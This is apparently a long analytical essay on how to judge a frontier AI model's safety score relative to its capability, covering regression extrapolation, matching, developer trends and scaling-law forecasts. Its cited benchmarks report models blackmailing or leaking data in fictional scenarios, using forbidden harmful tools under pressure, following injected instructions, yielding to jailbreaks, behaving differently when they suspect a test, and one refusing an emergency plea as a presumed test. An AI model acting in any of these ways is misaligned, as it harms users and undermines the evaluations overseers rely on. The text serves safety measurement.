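A harder problem is that skill and an unmeasured risk can look the same. Both produce returns that the usual factors explain poorly and that have little relation to other funds' returns. The invented option seller would have seemed highly distinctive in its first five years, because its steady 0.5% was unrelated to other funds' results, but in month 61 it would have fallen with them. Fung and Hsieh made a similar objection in another paper with the same main title, *The Risk in Hedge Fund Strategies: Alternative Alphas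 and Alternative Betas*. They argue that if hedge fund returns came mainly from individual skill, the funds would not do badly at the same time as ordinary investments when markets are under stress.

So the 3.5% is evidence that distinctive funds did better on average, but it's weak evidence about any one fund, and weakest about a fund whose strategy nobody has tried before.

### How far the comparison with funds goes

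Judging a record-setting AI model poses the same basic problem as judging the option seller, because a regression may fit everything observed so far and still be wrong about the conditions that matter. In most other respects, the model is harder to judge.

A fund with a five-year record has 60 monthly data points for a regression, so its β can be estimated from its own returns. A new model has only one data point, however often evaluators repeat the safety test. The slope of 1.25 in the invented safety data comes entirely from other models, and using it to judge the new model is like rating a fund on a single month's return with the average β of its competitors. Evaluators can get a few more points by running the model at different reasoning settings, but these usually cover a narrow range of capability, and safety might change differently between settings of one model than between models.

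Alpha is also an average over many months, so good and bad luck partly cancel. A model's residual is a single deviation, so it is closer to one month's ε than to α.

Investors can't arrange a market crash to see how a fund behaves, but evaluators can put a new model under pressure before its release, for instance with jailbreaks. This may reveal how the model fails, but evaluators still don't know how many failures to expect from a typical model of that capability.

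Teachers are easier to compare than funds or models. Most have many colleagues whose pupils had previously scored slightly lower than theirs, and many whose pupils had scored slightly higher. Even in the Lederman case, where the pupils were strong, the state could find 100 teachers with similar classes.

### Neighbours on one side only

An analyst who distrusts the straight line might copy the peer-group method and compare a new model with the existing models closest to it in capability, which is called nearest-neighbour matching. The new model's expected safety score is the average score of these neighbours, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a line or curve.

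This works well for a model in the middle of the data. Suppose each of the 21 invented models is exactly on the line, and the analyst uses the four other models nearest in capability to the one under assessment. For the model at 145, these are at 143, 144, 146 and 147. Their average capability is also 145, so the differences cancel.

When a new model is the most capable yet, all its neighbours are weaker. If safety rises with capability, their average safety is lower too.

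| Capability of the model | Four nearest models | Their average capability | Expected score from matching | Expected score from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 143, 144, 146, 147 | 145 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| 150 | 146 to 149 | 147.5 | 79.4 | 82.5 |
| 152 | 147 to 150 | 148.5 | 80.6 | 85 |
| 167 | 147 to 150 | 148.5 | 80.6 | 103.75 |

If the line is right, matching sets the standard too low by

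slope × (model's capability − average capability of its neighbours)

The error is 3 points for the model at 150, which is inside the support, and 23 points at 167. With a safety score of 92, the new model would get an adjusted score of +11.4 from matching and −11.75 from the line. On a test where more capable models do worse, the error has the opposite sign, so matching makes the new model look less safe for its capability than it is.

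Using fewer neighbours reduces the error only slightly. With the single nearest model, at 150, the expected score is 82.5, still 21 points below the line's value at 167. In data with realistic scatter, the comparison would also depend on whether that one model happened to be unusually safe or unsafe. More neighbours would average out the scatter but lower the expected score at 167 further, to 76.9 with ten.

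The analyst could correct for the difference in capability by fitting a line through the neighbours and extending it to the new model, but this is extrapolation again, with the slope estimated from fewer models than before.

Beyond the last data point, matching gives the same answer as a horizontal line. An analyst who uses it there therefore implicitly assumes that safety levels off, even though matching seems to require no assumption about the curve.

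Matching also fails to adjust for differences in capability among the new models. The models at 152 and 167 have the same four neighbours, so they have the same expected score. If both score 88 on the safety test, both get an adjusted score of +7.4, although one is 15 points more capable than the other. Analysts who rate each new model only against those four will end up ranking the new models by their raw safety scores.

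## Whether the relation between capability and safety holds for newer models

Straight lines, curves, ranks and matching all estimate a new model's expected safety score from older models. They all assume that safety still depends on capability as it did when developers built those older models. If that relation has changed, the estimate can be wrong whatever the shape of the curve, even in the middle of the data. For example, a typical model with a capability of 145 may be safer or less safe in 2026 than a typical model with the same capability was in 2024.

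### An audit of two groups of models

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether the relation holds for newer models by measuring the correlation between capability and safety in an older and a newer group of models. The older group had 21 models from 2024 and 2025, built by nine developers and ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. They measured capability by averaging two standardised test scores, one from a fixed set of 500 MMLU questions and one from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Both tests measure knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to use tools or carry out plans.

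The study compared capability with two kinds of safety. The misalignment test put each model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Each model made 100 decisions, and its score was the share in which it did neither. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The jailbreak test used 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three published jailbreaks, such as one that asks the model to play a character with no rules.

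The table gives the Spearman correlation between capability and the misalignment score.

| Group | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, 2024–25 | 21 | −0.44 | −0.85 to +0.09 |
| Models added in July 2026 | 19 | +0.07 | not given |
| Both groups | 40 | −0.16 | −0.54 to +0.22 |

More capable models tended to behave worse in the original group (correlation −0.44), but there was almost no relation in the added group (+0.07). Which correlation is used can change whether a new model looks safer or less safe than expected. Suppose the model is the most capable of 22 and ranks 10th from the bottom on safety. Using the original group's correlation, its expected rank is 11.5 − 0.44 × 10.5 = 6.9, so it looks about three places safer than expected. Using the added group's, its expected rank is 12.2, so it looks about two places less safe.

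The change may still be due to chance. Wang and colleagues estimate the difference between the original and the pooled correlation at +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The direct difference between the two groups is larger, at 0.51, but by the usual approximation this is only about 1.5 standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size would require about 60 models in each group, and more if models from the same developer resemble one another.

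Wang and colleagues also added the models in two batches, planning the second after seeing the first. The correlation was +0.54 for the first six models and +0.01 for the other thirteen. They correctly predicted that the pooled correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, but wrongly predicted that its interval would exclude −0.44. They treat the whole analysis as exploratory.

The correlation on the jailbreak test also rose, from +0.08 for the original models to +0.34 for the enlarged group of 41, but the interval for that change includes zero too. A different mix of developers doesn't explain the shift on the misalignment test, because subsets of the enlarged group with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17. A change between generations remains a possible explanation, but the data don't establish it.

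Even a clear change would not have shown whether the relation holds at higher capability. The added models are mostly newer, but Wang and colleagues don't list their capability scores, and at least one, Grok-4.3, is no more capable than the best of the original group. Its capability score is about the same as those of o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, two of the original models. The groups aren't cleanly split by date either, since the added one includes GPT-5, from August 2025. Some newer models were left out for technical reasons. For example, Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models gave too few usable answers on the capability tests or reasoned without stopping.

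The choice of scoring rule can change the relation between capability and safety even when the models and their answers stay the same. R-Judge, which tests how well models judge agents' records, uses F1 as its official score. F1 combines how many of the unsafe records a model catches with how many of the records it flags are actually unsafe. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while recognising harmless records had a correlation of 0.16. Answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models. An analyst who changes the scoring rule therefore has to rescore the old models before judging a new one.

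### Each developer has its own trend

A correlation across all developers may not hold for any one of them. Wang and colleagues calculated it separately for each of the six developers with at least four models.

| Developer | Capability and jailbreak safety | Capability and misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
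| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

Most of these numbers are weak evidence individually, because four models in random order would show a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, three times out of four. But if the differences between developers are real, what we should expect of a record-setting model depends on who developed it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's more capable models tended to behave better on the misalignment test, while in the original group as a whole, more capable models tended to behave worse. A new model from either company could therefore be typical for its developer and still look unusually safe compared with the trend line for all developers.

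Models with similar capability scored very differently on the misalignment test. For example, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Across the upper part of the capability range, scores ran from 0.01 to 1.00. This spread is far larger than expected from chance variation between decisions, since each model's standard error was at most 0.05. The choice of scenarios could still explain part of it, because the blackmail and leaking halves of the test agreed only moderately.

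The trend is so weak that the expected score is close to the average at every capability level, and the models' scores scatter widely around it. Adjusting for capability therefore leaves the models in nearly the same order as the raw scores. An analyst could report from the raw scores alone that DeepSeek-V3 was much less safe than o3-mini.

### GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of advice

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, October 2026) includes a model well outside the range of the others. The benchmark uses 400 messages written as if from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solutions, such as a domestic worker whose employer holds her passport. The messages never state the constraint outright, so a model has to infer it. Another language model scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5.

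Iranmanesh and colleagues use a score called Capability for whether the person could act on the advice. Two other scores cover physical harm (injury, arrest and death) and social harm (punishment by the person's family, employer or community), with higher scores for safer advice. Capability in this sense is much narrower than general ability, and the same judge scored capability and harm from the same answers. The data are still useful for working through an adjusted score on real models.

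GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.17 on Capability, 0.54 points above the next best model. The other 14 models range from 1.51 to 3.63, so it lies beyond them by a quarter of their range. Fitting a straight line to those 14 gives

expected harm score = 1.22 + 0.506 × Capability

GPT-6.1 Sol's average harm score was 3.08, the highest of all 15 models but 0.25 below the 3.33 expected at its capability score of 4.17. The 95% prediction interval is ±0.42, so a gap of this size is within the normal scatter even if the line is right.

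Iranmanesh and colleagues observe that harm scores stop rising with Capability above about 2.7. If the relation is flat above that point, GPT-6.1 Sol's expected harm score is 2.85, the average for the nine other models in that range, and its residual is +0.23. The table also gives the two kinds of harm separately.

| Harm score | GPT-6.1 Sol | Expected, straight line | Residual | Expected, flat above 2.7 | Residual |
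|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 3.48 | 3.38 | +0.10 | 2.98 | +0.50 |
| Social | 2.68 | 3.28 | −0.60 | 2.72 | −0.04 |
| Average | 3.08 | 3.33 | −0.25 | 2.85 | +0.23 |

The choice of curve reverses the sign of the average, as it did for the invented model. But GPT-6.1 Sol does better on physical harm than on social harm under both curves, by about half a point or more, which makes that finding more reliable than either average.

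These 14 models show a bend, unlike the invented data. A line that rises to a Capability of 3.1 and then stays flat reduces the sum of squared residuals from 0.32 to 0.11 and gives GPT-6.1 Sol a residual of +0.16. This is a good reason to prefer the flatter curve between 1.51 and 3.63, but it can't show whether harm scores stay flat from 3.63 to 4.17.

The result also depends on which older models the regression includes. The four weakest models had better harm scores than Capability scores. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that these models often said less, and that a generic answer with little detail may avoid recommending anything dangerous. If an analyst excludes these four because their safety comes from saying less, a straight line through the remaining ten predicts 3.05, and the residual is +0.03.

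GPT-6.1 Sol also has the widest gap between its Capability and harm scores, at 1.09 points. The gap widens with Capability for any model that follows the trend, so its size alone doesn't show that safety lags behind capability. The straight line rises by only about half a point per point of Capability, so a model exactly on it at a Capability of 4.17 would have a gap of 0.84. On the flat curve, the gap would be 1.32.

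### Twelve models under pressure

An older comparison also found little relation between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each model had a safe tool and a harmful one that could do the same job. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described its consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, and up to 12 increasingly urgent messages pressed the model to finish the task.

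On average, the models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. The rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between safety and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) was about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues use that rating as a measure of general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had treated it as a measure of alignment.

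A correlation of 0.10 from 12 models is compatible with anything from about −0.5 to +0.6, so there could still be a substantial relation in either direction. The test is also nearly a year old. One of the stronger models tested, o3, scored about 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 27 points below the present record. The result supports the view that capability was a poor predictor of this kind of safety in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the models developers are releasing now.

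### Safety training that improves with time

One reason for the relation to change is that developers improved their safety training during the same years in which they made models more capable. A commenter on the work of Ren and colleagues raised this possibility, and a simple formula shows what it does to the line. Suppose that

safety = a + c × capability + t × years

where c is the effect of capability itself and t is the yearly gain from better safety training. If capability rises steadily by r points a year, a regression on capability alone can't separate the two, and its slope is

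b = c + t / r

The invented line has a slope of 1.25, so the safety score rises 1.25 points for each point on the capability index. Capability itself could account for 0.5 of those points and better safety training for the other 0.75. Epoch AI estimates that capability rises 14 index points a year, so in this case safety training would add 10.5 points a year to the safety score. The line would then predict well for as long as capability and safety training both kept improving at these rates.

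Suppose the model at 167 comes out six months after the previous leader at 150. At the old pace, a gain of 17 points would have taken nearly 15 months, so the line includes about 15 months of progress in safety training. With only six months of that progress, the expected score is 82.5 + 8.5 + 5.25 = 96.25 instead of 103.75. If the model scores 92, its residual is −4.25 instead of −11.75. A sudden jump in capability thus makes the ordinary residual too low. If safety training speeds up instead, residuals rise for new models generally, and one developer may get credit for methods that the whole industry has adopted.

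This progress appears to differ between developers. Under pressure, OpenAI's GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 46.1% of the scenarios run by Sehwag and colleagues, and its later o3 did so in 10.5%. Google's rate barely changed, from 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without pressure, the rate rose from 3.7% to 37.1% between the same two Google models.

The results of Iranmanesh and colleagues also vary by developer. Between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, Capability rose by 0.71 points while the average harm score fell by 0.09. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, Capability rose by 1.42 points while the average harm score fell by 0.49, mostly because of less physical harm.

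In each of these pairs, the later model was also more capable, so the effect of time can't be separated from that of capability. Comparisons with newer but smaller models are more useful. Qwen 3 8B is newer than Qwen 2.5 32B but has about a quarter of its parameters, and it used the harmful tool in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 22.9% for the older model. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that newer models aren't necessarily safer.

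An analyst could add release date to the regression. But date and capability rise together among the leading models, so the coefficients would depend heavily on small recent models and large older ones. A new model more capable than any before it would also be outside the range of the data on both date and capability.

### Harm that takes skill

Weak models can look safe because they are unable to carry out some kinds of harm. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, 0.89, though it was one of the weakest. Inability isn't the only influence on the score, since Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA but scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

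Scores on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, can depend heavily on how invalid answers are counted. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid answers for 116 of 300 items, so its safety score is 74% if every invalid answer counts as safe and 12% if every one counts as a successful attack. All of o3-mini's answers were valid, so its score is 87% either way. More capable models tended to give a larger share of valid answers (correlation 0.55), so the way invalid answers are counted changes the slope of the line relating safety to capability.

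The direction of the error depends on when models acquire the skill. Suppose no existing model can complete a certain attack, so they all score 100 and the line is flat. The first model able to carry out the attack will have a negative residual if it ever does so. That correctly reflects a new danger, but the model may be no more willing to attack than earlier models were. Once several models can carry out the attack, a straight line fitted to old and new models slopes downwards. The line keeps falling beyond the data, so a later model can get a positive residual merely because it behaves no worse than the models just before it.

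Testers can reduce the problem by making the harmful action easy. In the scenarios of Sehwag and colleagues, the harmful tool needs no input, so even a weak model can use it. Small models no longer looked safe as a group, and the two smallest, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, used the tool in 66.5% and 75.2% of scenarios. Such a test measures willingness more fairly, but it can't show how much damage a more capable model could do with tools it has to work out for itself.

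### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it realises it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a set of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They report the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

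The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. Anthropic's models went from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, though Haiku's small size may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's went from 0.78 to 0.83. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also links recognition to model family, size and type of training. If recognition improves with each generation, it will affect the newest model's safety scores the most.

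Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. They note that a model that recognises a test might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

*SayDo* (2026), a November benchmark of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% otherwise. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

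Suppose suspicion causes the whole difference of 15 percentage points. If older models suspect a test in 20% of episodes and a new one in 80%, the new model's safety score will be 0.6 × 15 = 9 points higher, even if they all behave identically in real use. Its residual will also be 9 points too high, and more trials of the same test won't reduce the error.

That probably overstates the real effect. Models may become suspicious mainly in episodes where the danger is obvious and they would have acted safely anyway. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, and then carried out the dangerous instruction. *SayDo* also found no sign of suspicion in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2. But a summary may leave such thoughts out, and a model can recognise a test without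 writing that it has.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also give a worse answer. In one message written by Iranmanesh and colleagues, a Tibetan man whose wife is in labour asks whether the officers arresting him at a checkpoint would take money to release him. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that the scenario seemed constructed to make bribery look reasonable, and declined to advise it. The refusal may have been right, but the model treated an emergency as a test and did not address it. A model that reacts this way scores lower on a benchmark that rewards useful advice, and its residual is too low if it would have helped someone it believed to be real.

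## Where extrapolation from smaller or older models has worked

Before paying for a large training run, AI developers routinely train many small models to forecast how well the large one will do, and these forecasts are often accurate. If they can be accurate far beyond the data, forecasts of safety might be too.

Most of them use a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data used to train it. For a language model, loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The best-known version comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

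loss = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training data. The developer estimates the other five quantities from the small models, then puts the large model's N and D into the formula. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, which neither a larger model nor more data can reduce.

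### Forecasts of loss

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models to develop a refined law called Farseer, in which B and β change with the size of the model. They left some larger models out of the fit and used Farseer to predict the loss of each. For the largest, with 25.1 billion parameters, the prediction was off by 0.47%. Both Farseer and the Chinchilla formula came close over all the test points, with average errors of 0.50% and 2.68% respectively.

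Predictions were also more accurate when the extrapolation was shorter. When Li and colleagues fitted Farseer to models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, its error for models with 6.4 billion was 0.60%, and this fell to 0.06% when the fit included models of up to 5.4 billion.

In *Predict before you train* (2026), Uslu, Nachman and Ré tested the Chinchilla formula on models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. They fitted the formula to 136 small training runs, then trained five larger models using up to 113 times the computation of the largest run in the fit.

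| Parameters | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The formula's errors are below 1%, but the five measured losses differ by less than 4%. Guessing their actual average, 0.769, for every model would have given an average error of 0.9%, compared with 0.26% for the formula. The formula predicted about 92% of the variation among the five models, which is a fairer measure of its accuracy and still impressive for such a long extrapolation.

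The formula remained uncertain, though. Uslu and colleagues found that values of E from 0 to about 0.2 fit the small runs almost equally well, because a change in β can make up for a change in E. The predictions from these different versions would eventually diverge at larger scales.

Zhao and Ren (2026) give a reason for more caution in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*. Real loss curves bend away from a simple power law, and adding terms to follow the bend can make forecasts worse. The extra terms are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of small models, so small measurement errors can cause large forecast errors. Their method had an average error of 5.89% on held-out results from Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 10.22% on a version of Pythia trained on text without duplicates.

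### An error at the edge of the range

A safety score is a test result, which is further removed from training than loss is. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case, scores on chess puzzles, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small models on human games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. They fitted a formula that predicts the share of puzzles a model solves from its size, the amount of data in its first stage of training and the computation used in the second.

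To test the formula, they removed all models of one size, fitted it again and predicted the missing results.

| Size left out | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | 1.3 |
| 50 million | 1.6 |
| 200 million | 1.7 |
| 680 million | 4.8 |

The error roughly tripled for the largest size, the only one that required extrapolating to bigger models. Shen and colleagues treat 4.8 points as the minimum error to expect for even larger models. Extrapolation may not fully explain the increase. Two runs with 410 million parameters, which is within the fitted range, had errors of 3.2 and 3.7 points, so the formula may simply be less accurate for bigger models.

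Shen and colleagues fitted it to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models had nearly perfect scores, which made their improvement look slower than it was.

### One scale for models from many developers

In all these studies, one team trained every model in much the same way. A capability-adjusted safety score has to compare models from different developers, and the closest precedent is a study from 2024. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used nearly 100 public models instead of training their own. Their method has four steps:

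1. Collect each model's results on standard tests. For the main analysis, this meant 77 base models from 21 families and eight tests, covering knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming and truthfulness.
2. Reduce the results to three principal components. These captured about 97% of the variation, and the first one alone captured nearly 80%.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on some other task from a weighted sum of the three components.
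4. Put a stronger model's components into the fitted curve to predict its score on that task.

The components replace training computation, which is a poor scale for comparing models from different developers because some get much more ability than others from the same computation. Within most model families, however, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation. Ruan and colleagues took this as a sign that families differ mainly in efficiency, and that one curve could fit them all.

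In the main test, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. Other researchers had called some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, "emergent" because models seemed to go from guessing to competence without warning. The curves predicted fairly accurately where performance would start to rise sharply, and did much better than curves based on training computation.

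A second test used instruction-tuned models and two benchmarks for agents. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the first benchmark, GPT-4 on the second) and report accurate predictions for them. When they held out the top 20% on the first benchmark, the predictions were somewhat too low. That error might be acceptable in a forecast, since the general trend was right, but on a safety test the same error would have tended to make the held-out models look safer than expected.

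Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is better evidence than an ordinary held-out test, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that didn't exist yet. The formulas predicted performance well on the "emergent" tasks but less accurately on arithmetic problems answered without step-by-step reasoning.

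The choice of models for the fit mattered more than their number. Twelve models, chosen as whole families to cover a wide range of ability, gave nearly the same curves as all 47. Random selections did much worse, even with 16 models. Safety data sets often include whichever models happened to be available.

Donahue used a similar idea to forecast the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The forecast agreed with METR's later estimate, but METR's interval was so wide that many other forecasts would also have agreed.

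### A truthfulness test in the same data

All these forecasts predict one kind of ability from another, or from the resources used in training. But one of the eight tests Ruan and colleagues used to measure capability was TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. Ren and colleagues counted truthfulness tests as safety benchmarks. The published scores therefore show how performance on a safety benchmark changed as models grew.

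| Family | Smallest model | Truthfulness | Largest model | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 47.5% | 12 billion | 33.0% |
| OPT | 125 million | 42.9% | 66 billion | 35.4% |
| BLOOM | 560 million | 42.4% | 176 billion | 39.8% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 34.3% | 65 billion | 43.4% |
| Qwen1.5 | 500 million | 38.3% | 72 billion | 59.6% |

Truthfulness fell with size in the first three families, which are older and generally weaker, and rose with size in the other two. A very weak model may not have learned the popular misconceptions the test covers, while a strong one may have learned that they are wrong. An analyst with data from only the first three families would have expected stronger models to be less truthful.

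The OPT models allow a test within a single recipe, since they all trained on the same amount of data. A straight line relating truthfulness to the logarithm of training computation, fitted to six of the models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, comes within about 0.3 percentage points of every score. It predicts 31.0% for the model with 66 billion parameters, which used five times as much computation as the largest of the six. That model scored 35.4%, which is 4.4 points above the prediction and about 14 times the line's largest error on the six models. An adjusted score would credit those 4.4 points to safety work, although nobody had done any.

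### What a safety forecast would need

The successful forecasts either covered models trained with a controlled recipe or compared models with different recipes on a good common scale. A safety forecast can also use a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, though its estimates are least certain for the newest models. However, that scale ranks models by ability, and developers choose their safety training separately, so equally capable models can differ greatly in safety, as o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did on the misalignment test by Wang and colleagues.

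An analyst could use only one developer's models so that the training recipe varies less, but would then have far fewer data points. Ruan and colleagues found that forecasts from one model family usually needed at least five models, and even then whether they worked depended on the task. Forecasts for Qwen1.5 and OPT each worked on one task and failed on another. Wang and colleagues had five or more models from only three developers.

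The outcome also has to change smoothly, and precise measurement helps. Li and colleagues measured loss on 30 million tokens (words or parts of words), so chance had little effect on the result. If a model behaves safely 90% of the time, its score on a safety test with 100 independent items has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Safety scores can also reach a ceiling, or change abruptly when models become able to carry out a harmful task. Scores on some benchmarks may still change smoothly enough to extrapolate, but each benchmark has to be checked separately.

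These forecasts were checked on models not used to fit them. Analysts can do the same for safety by predicting an older model's score from the models before it. The OPT example is a small test of this kind, and the forecast failed.

### When the forecast error becomes the score

Even a forecast that passes such a test may not be accurate enough for an adjusted score. In an adjusted score, any difference between the new model's result and the forecast counts as the model's merit or fault, whereas a forecaster would count it as an error in the forecast.

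In the physics study, the loss was 0.0052 above the prediction for the model with 16 million parameters and 0.0026 below it for the one with 35 million. Uslu and colleagues reasonably treat both differences as errors in the formula. With adjusted scores, the first model would appear worse than expected and the second better, although the same team trained both with the same recipe.

Ruan and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi models were far more capable than their training computation would suggest. But other models had generated some of Phi's training data, and the total didn't include the computation used to generate it. That omission probably explains at least part of Phi's apparent efficiency.

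A small enough forecast error would make adjusted scores usable despite all this. What counts as small depends on how much models of the same capability really differ in safety. Suppose that these differences have a standard deviation of s, that the curve error has a standard deviation of e, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. If we ignore noise in the test itself, the chance that an adjusted score has the wrong sign, calling a safer-than-typical model less safe or the reverse, is

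arctan(e / s) / π

with the angle in radians.

| Curve error relative to real differences (e / s) | Chance of the wrong sign | Share of the variation in adjusted scores that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 80% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 35% | 20% |

The sign will be wrong less than one time in ten only if the curve error is below about a third of the typical difference between models. That difference is about 6 points in the invented data, so the limit is 2 points. An error of 4.8 points, as in the chess study, would give the wrong sign about one time in five. At a capability of 167, the expected scores from the four curves fitted earlier have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If that is a fair guide to the curve error, the sign would be wrong almost a third of the time.

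Extreme cases are easier to detect. If a model is 12 points less safe than typical, a curve error with a standard deviation of 6 points would hide this only about 2% of the time. An adjusted score could therefore be too imprecise to rank ordinary models but still give a useful warning about a very unsafe one. This assumes that the curve is as likely to be too high as too low, which wasn't the case for the held-out agents.

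Forecasts on the advice benchmark by Iranmanesh and colleagues are far less accurate than they need to be. The 14 weaker models are typically about 0.16 points from the straight line, but the straight and flat curves give predictions for GPT-6.1 Sol that differ by 0.48 points. On the misalignment test, models of similar capability differ so much that a forecast error of 5 or even 10 percentage points would rarely matter, but adjusting for capability hardly changes the ranking. The better capability predicts safety, the less models differ after the adjustment, so the more accurate the forecast has to be.

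## What can be reported about a model beyond the data

Evaluators can say a good deal about a record-setting model without relying on a straight line extended beyond the data. They can put limits on its adjusted score, postpone the score, or replace it with something that needs no extrapolation. We again use the example of the invented model with a capability of 167 and a safety score of 92, and now add that its safety test has 500 items.

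### Stating the distance

An analyst should at least report the new model's distance from the support beside its score. This distance is the new model's capability minus the highest capability among the models that took the same safety test. For the invented model, it is 167 − 150 = 17 points, or 85% of the width of the support. Readers then know not to treat its score of −11.75 like the same score for a model at 145, which is inside the support.

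But error doesn't grow at a fixed rate with distance from the data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods of producing prediction intervals on seven engineering data sets. Two of the tests held out roughly the top quarter of the data. The typical prediction error grew 1.4-fold for a power plant's output in hotter weather and 70-fold for the resistance of a yacht's hull at higher speeds.

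Pfister and Bühlmann suggest an extrapolation score based on the gap between their upper and lower bounds. Suppose the slope in the invented data stays between 0 and 1.25 beyond 150. The possible expected scores then span 2.5 points for a model at 152, 8.75 at 157 and 17.5 at 167, where the test's maximum of 100 cuts the range short. This gap expresses a model's distance from the data in points of safety, but it is only as reliable as the assumed limits on the slope.

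### Backtesting the line

A backtest shows how well the same method would have predicted the safety of earlier models. For each earlier model that set a capability record, the analyst fits the line only to models released before it, predicts its safety score and notes the error. These errors provide a margin of error for the newest model's predicted score.

Suppose five earlier record-setters scored 4, 7, 2, 9 and 6 points below their predictions. The line was 5.6 points too high on average, so a new model with a residual of −11.75 is only about 6 points worse than expected from those earlier models. With only five earlier errors for comparison, a difference of that size isn't unusual.

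No one appears to have published a backtest of a regression of safety on capability, though backtesting is established for capability alone. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each later group using formulas fitted to all the groups before it. Across six ability tests, the typical error for frontier models was 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the forecasting method. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also fits models one release period at a time, again only for capability.

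Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Alignment Forecasting*. They tried to predict whether further training on a given data set would make a model more prone to failures such as deception or sycophancy. They developed the forecasts on 12 weaker models and tested them on the five most capable. Their best method had an AUROC of 0.80, where guessing scores 0.5. It combined its four inputs in a linear formula, because more flexible formulas did worse on the stronger models. This is encouraging, but the method predicts how training data affects answers to multiple-choice questions, not how safe a new model will be overall.

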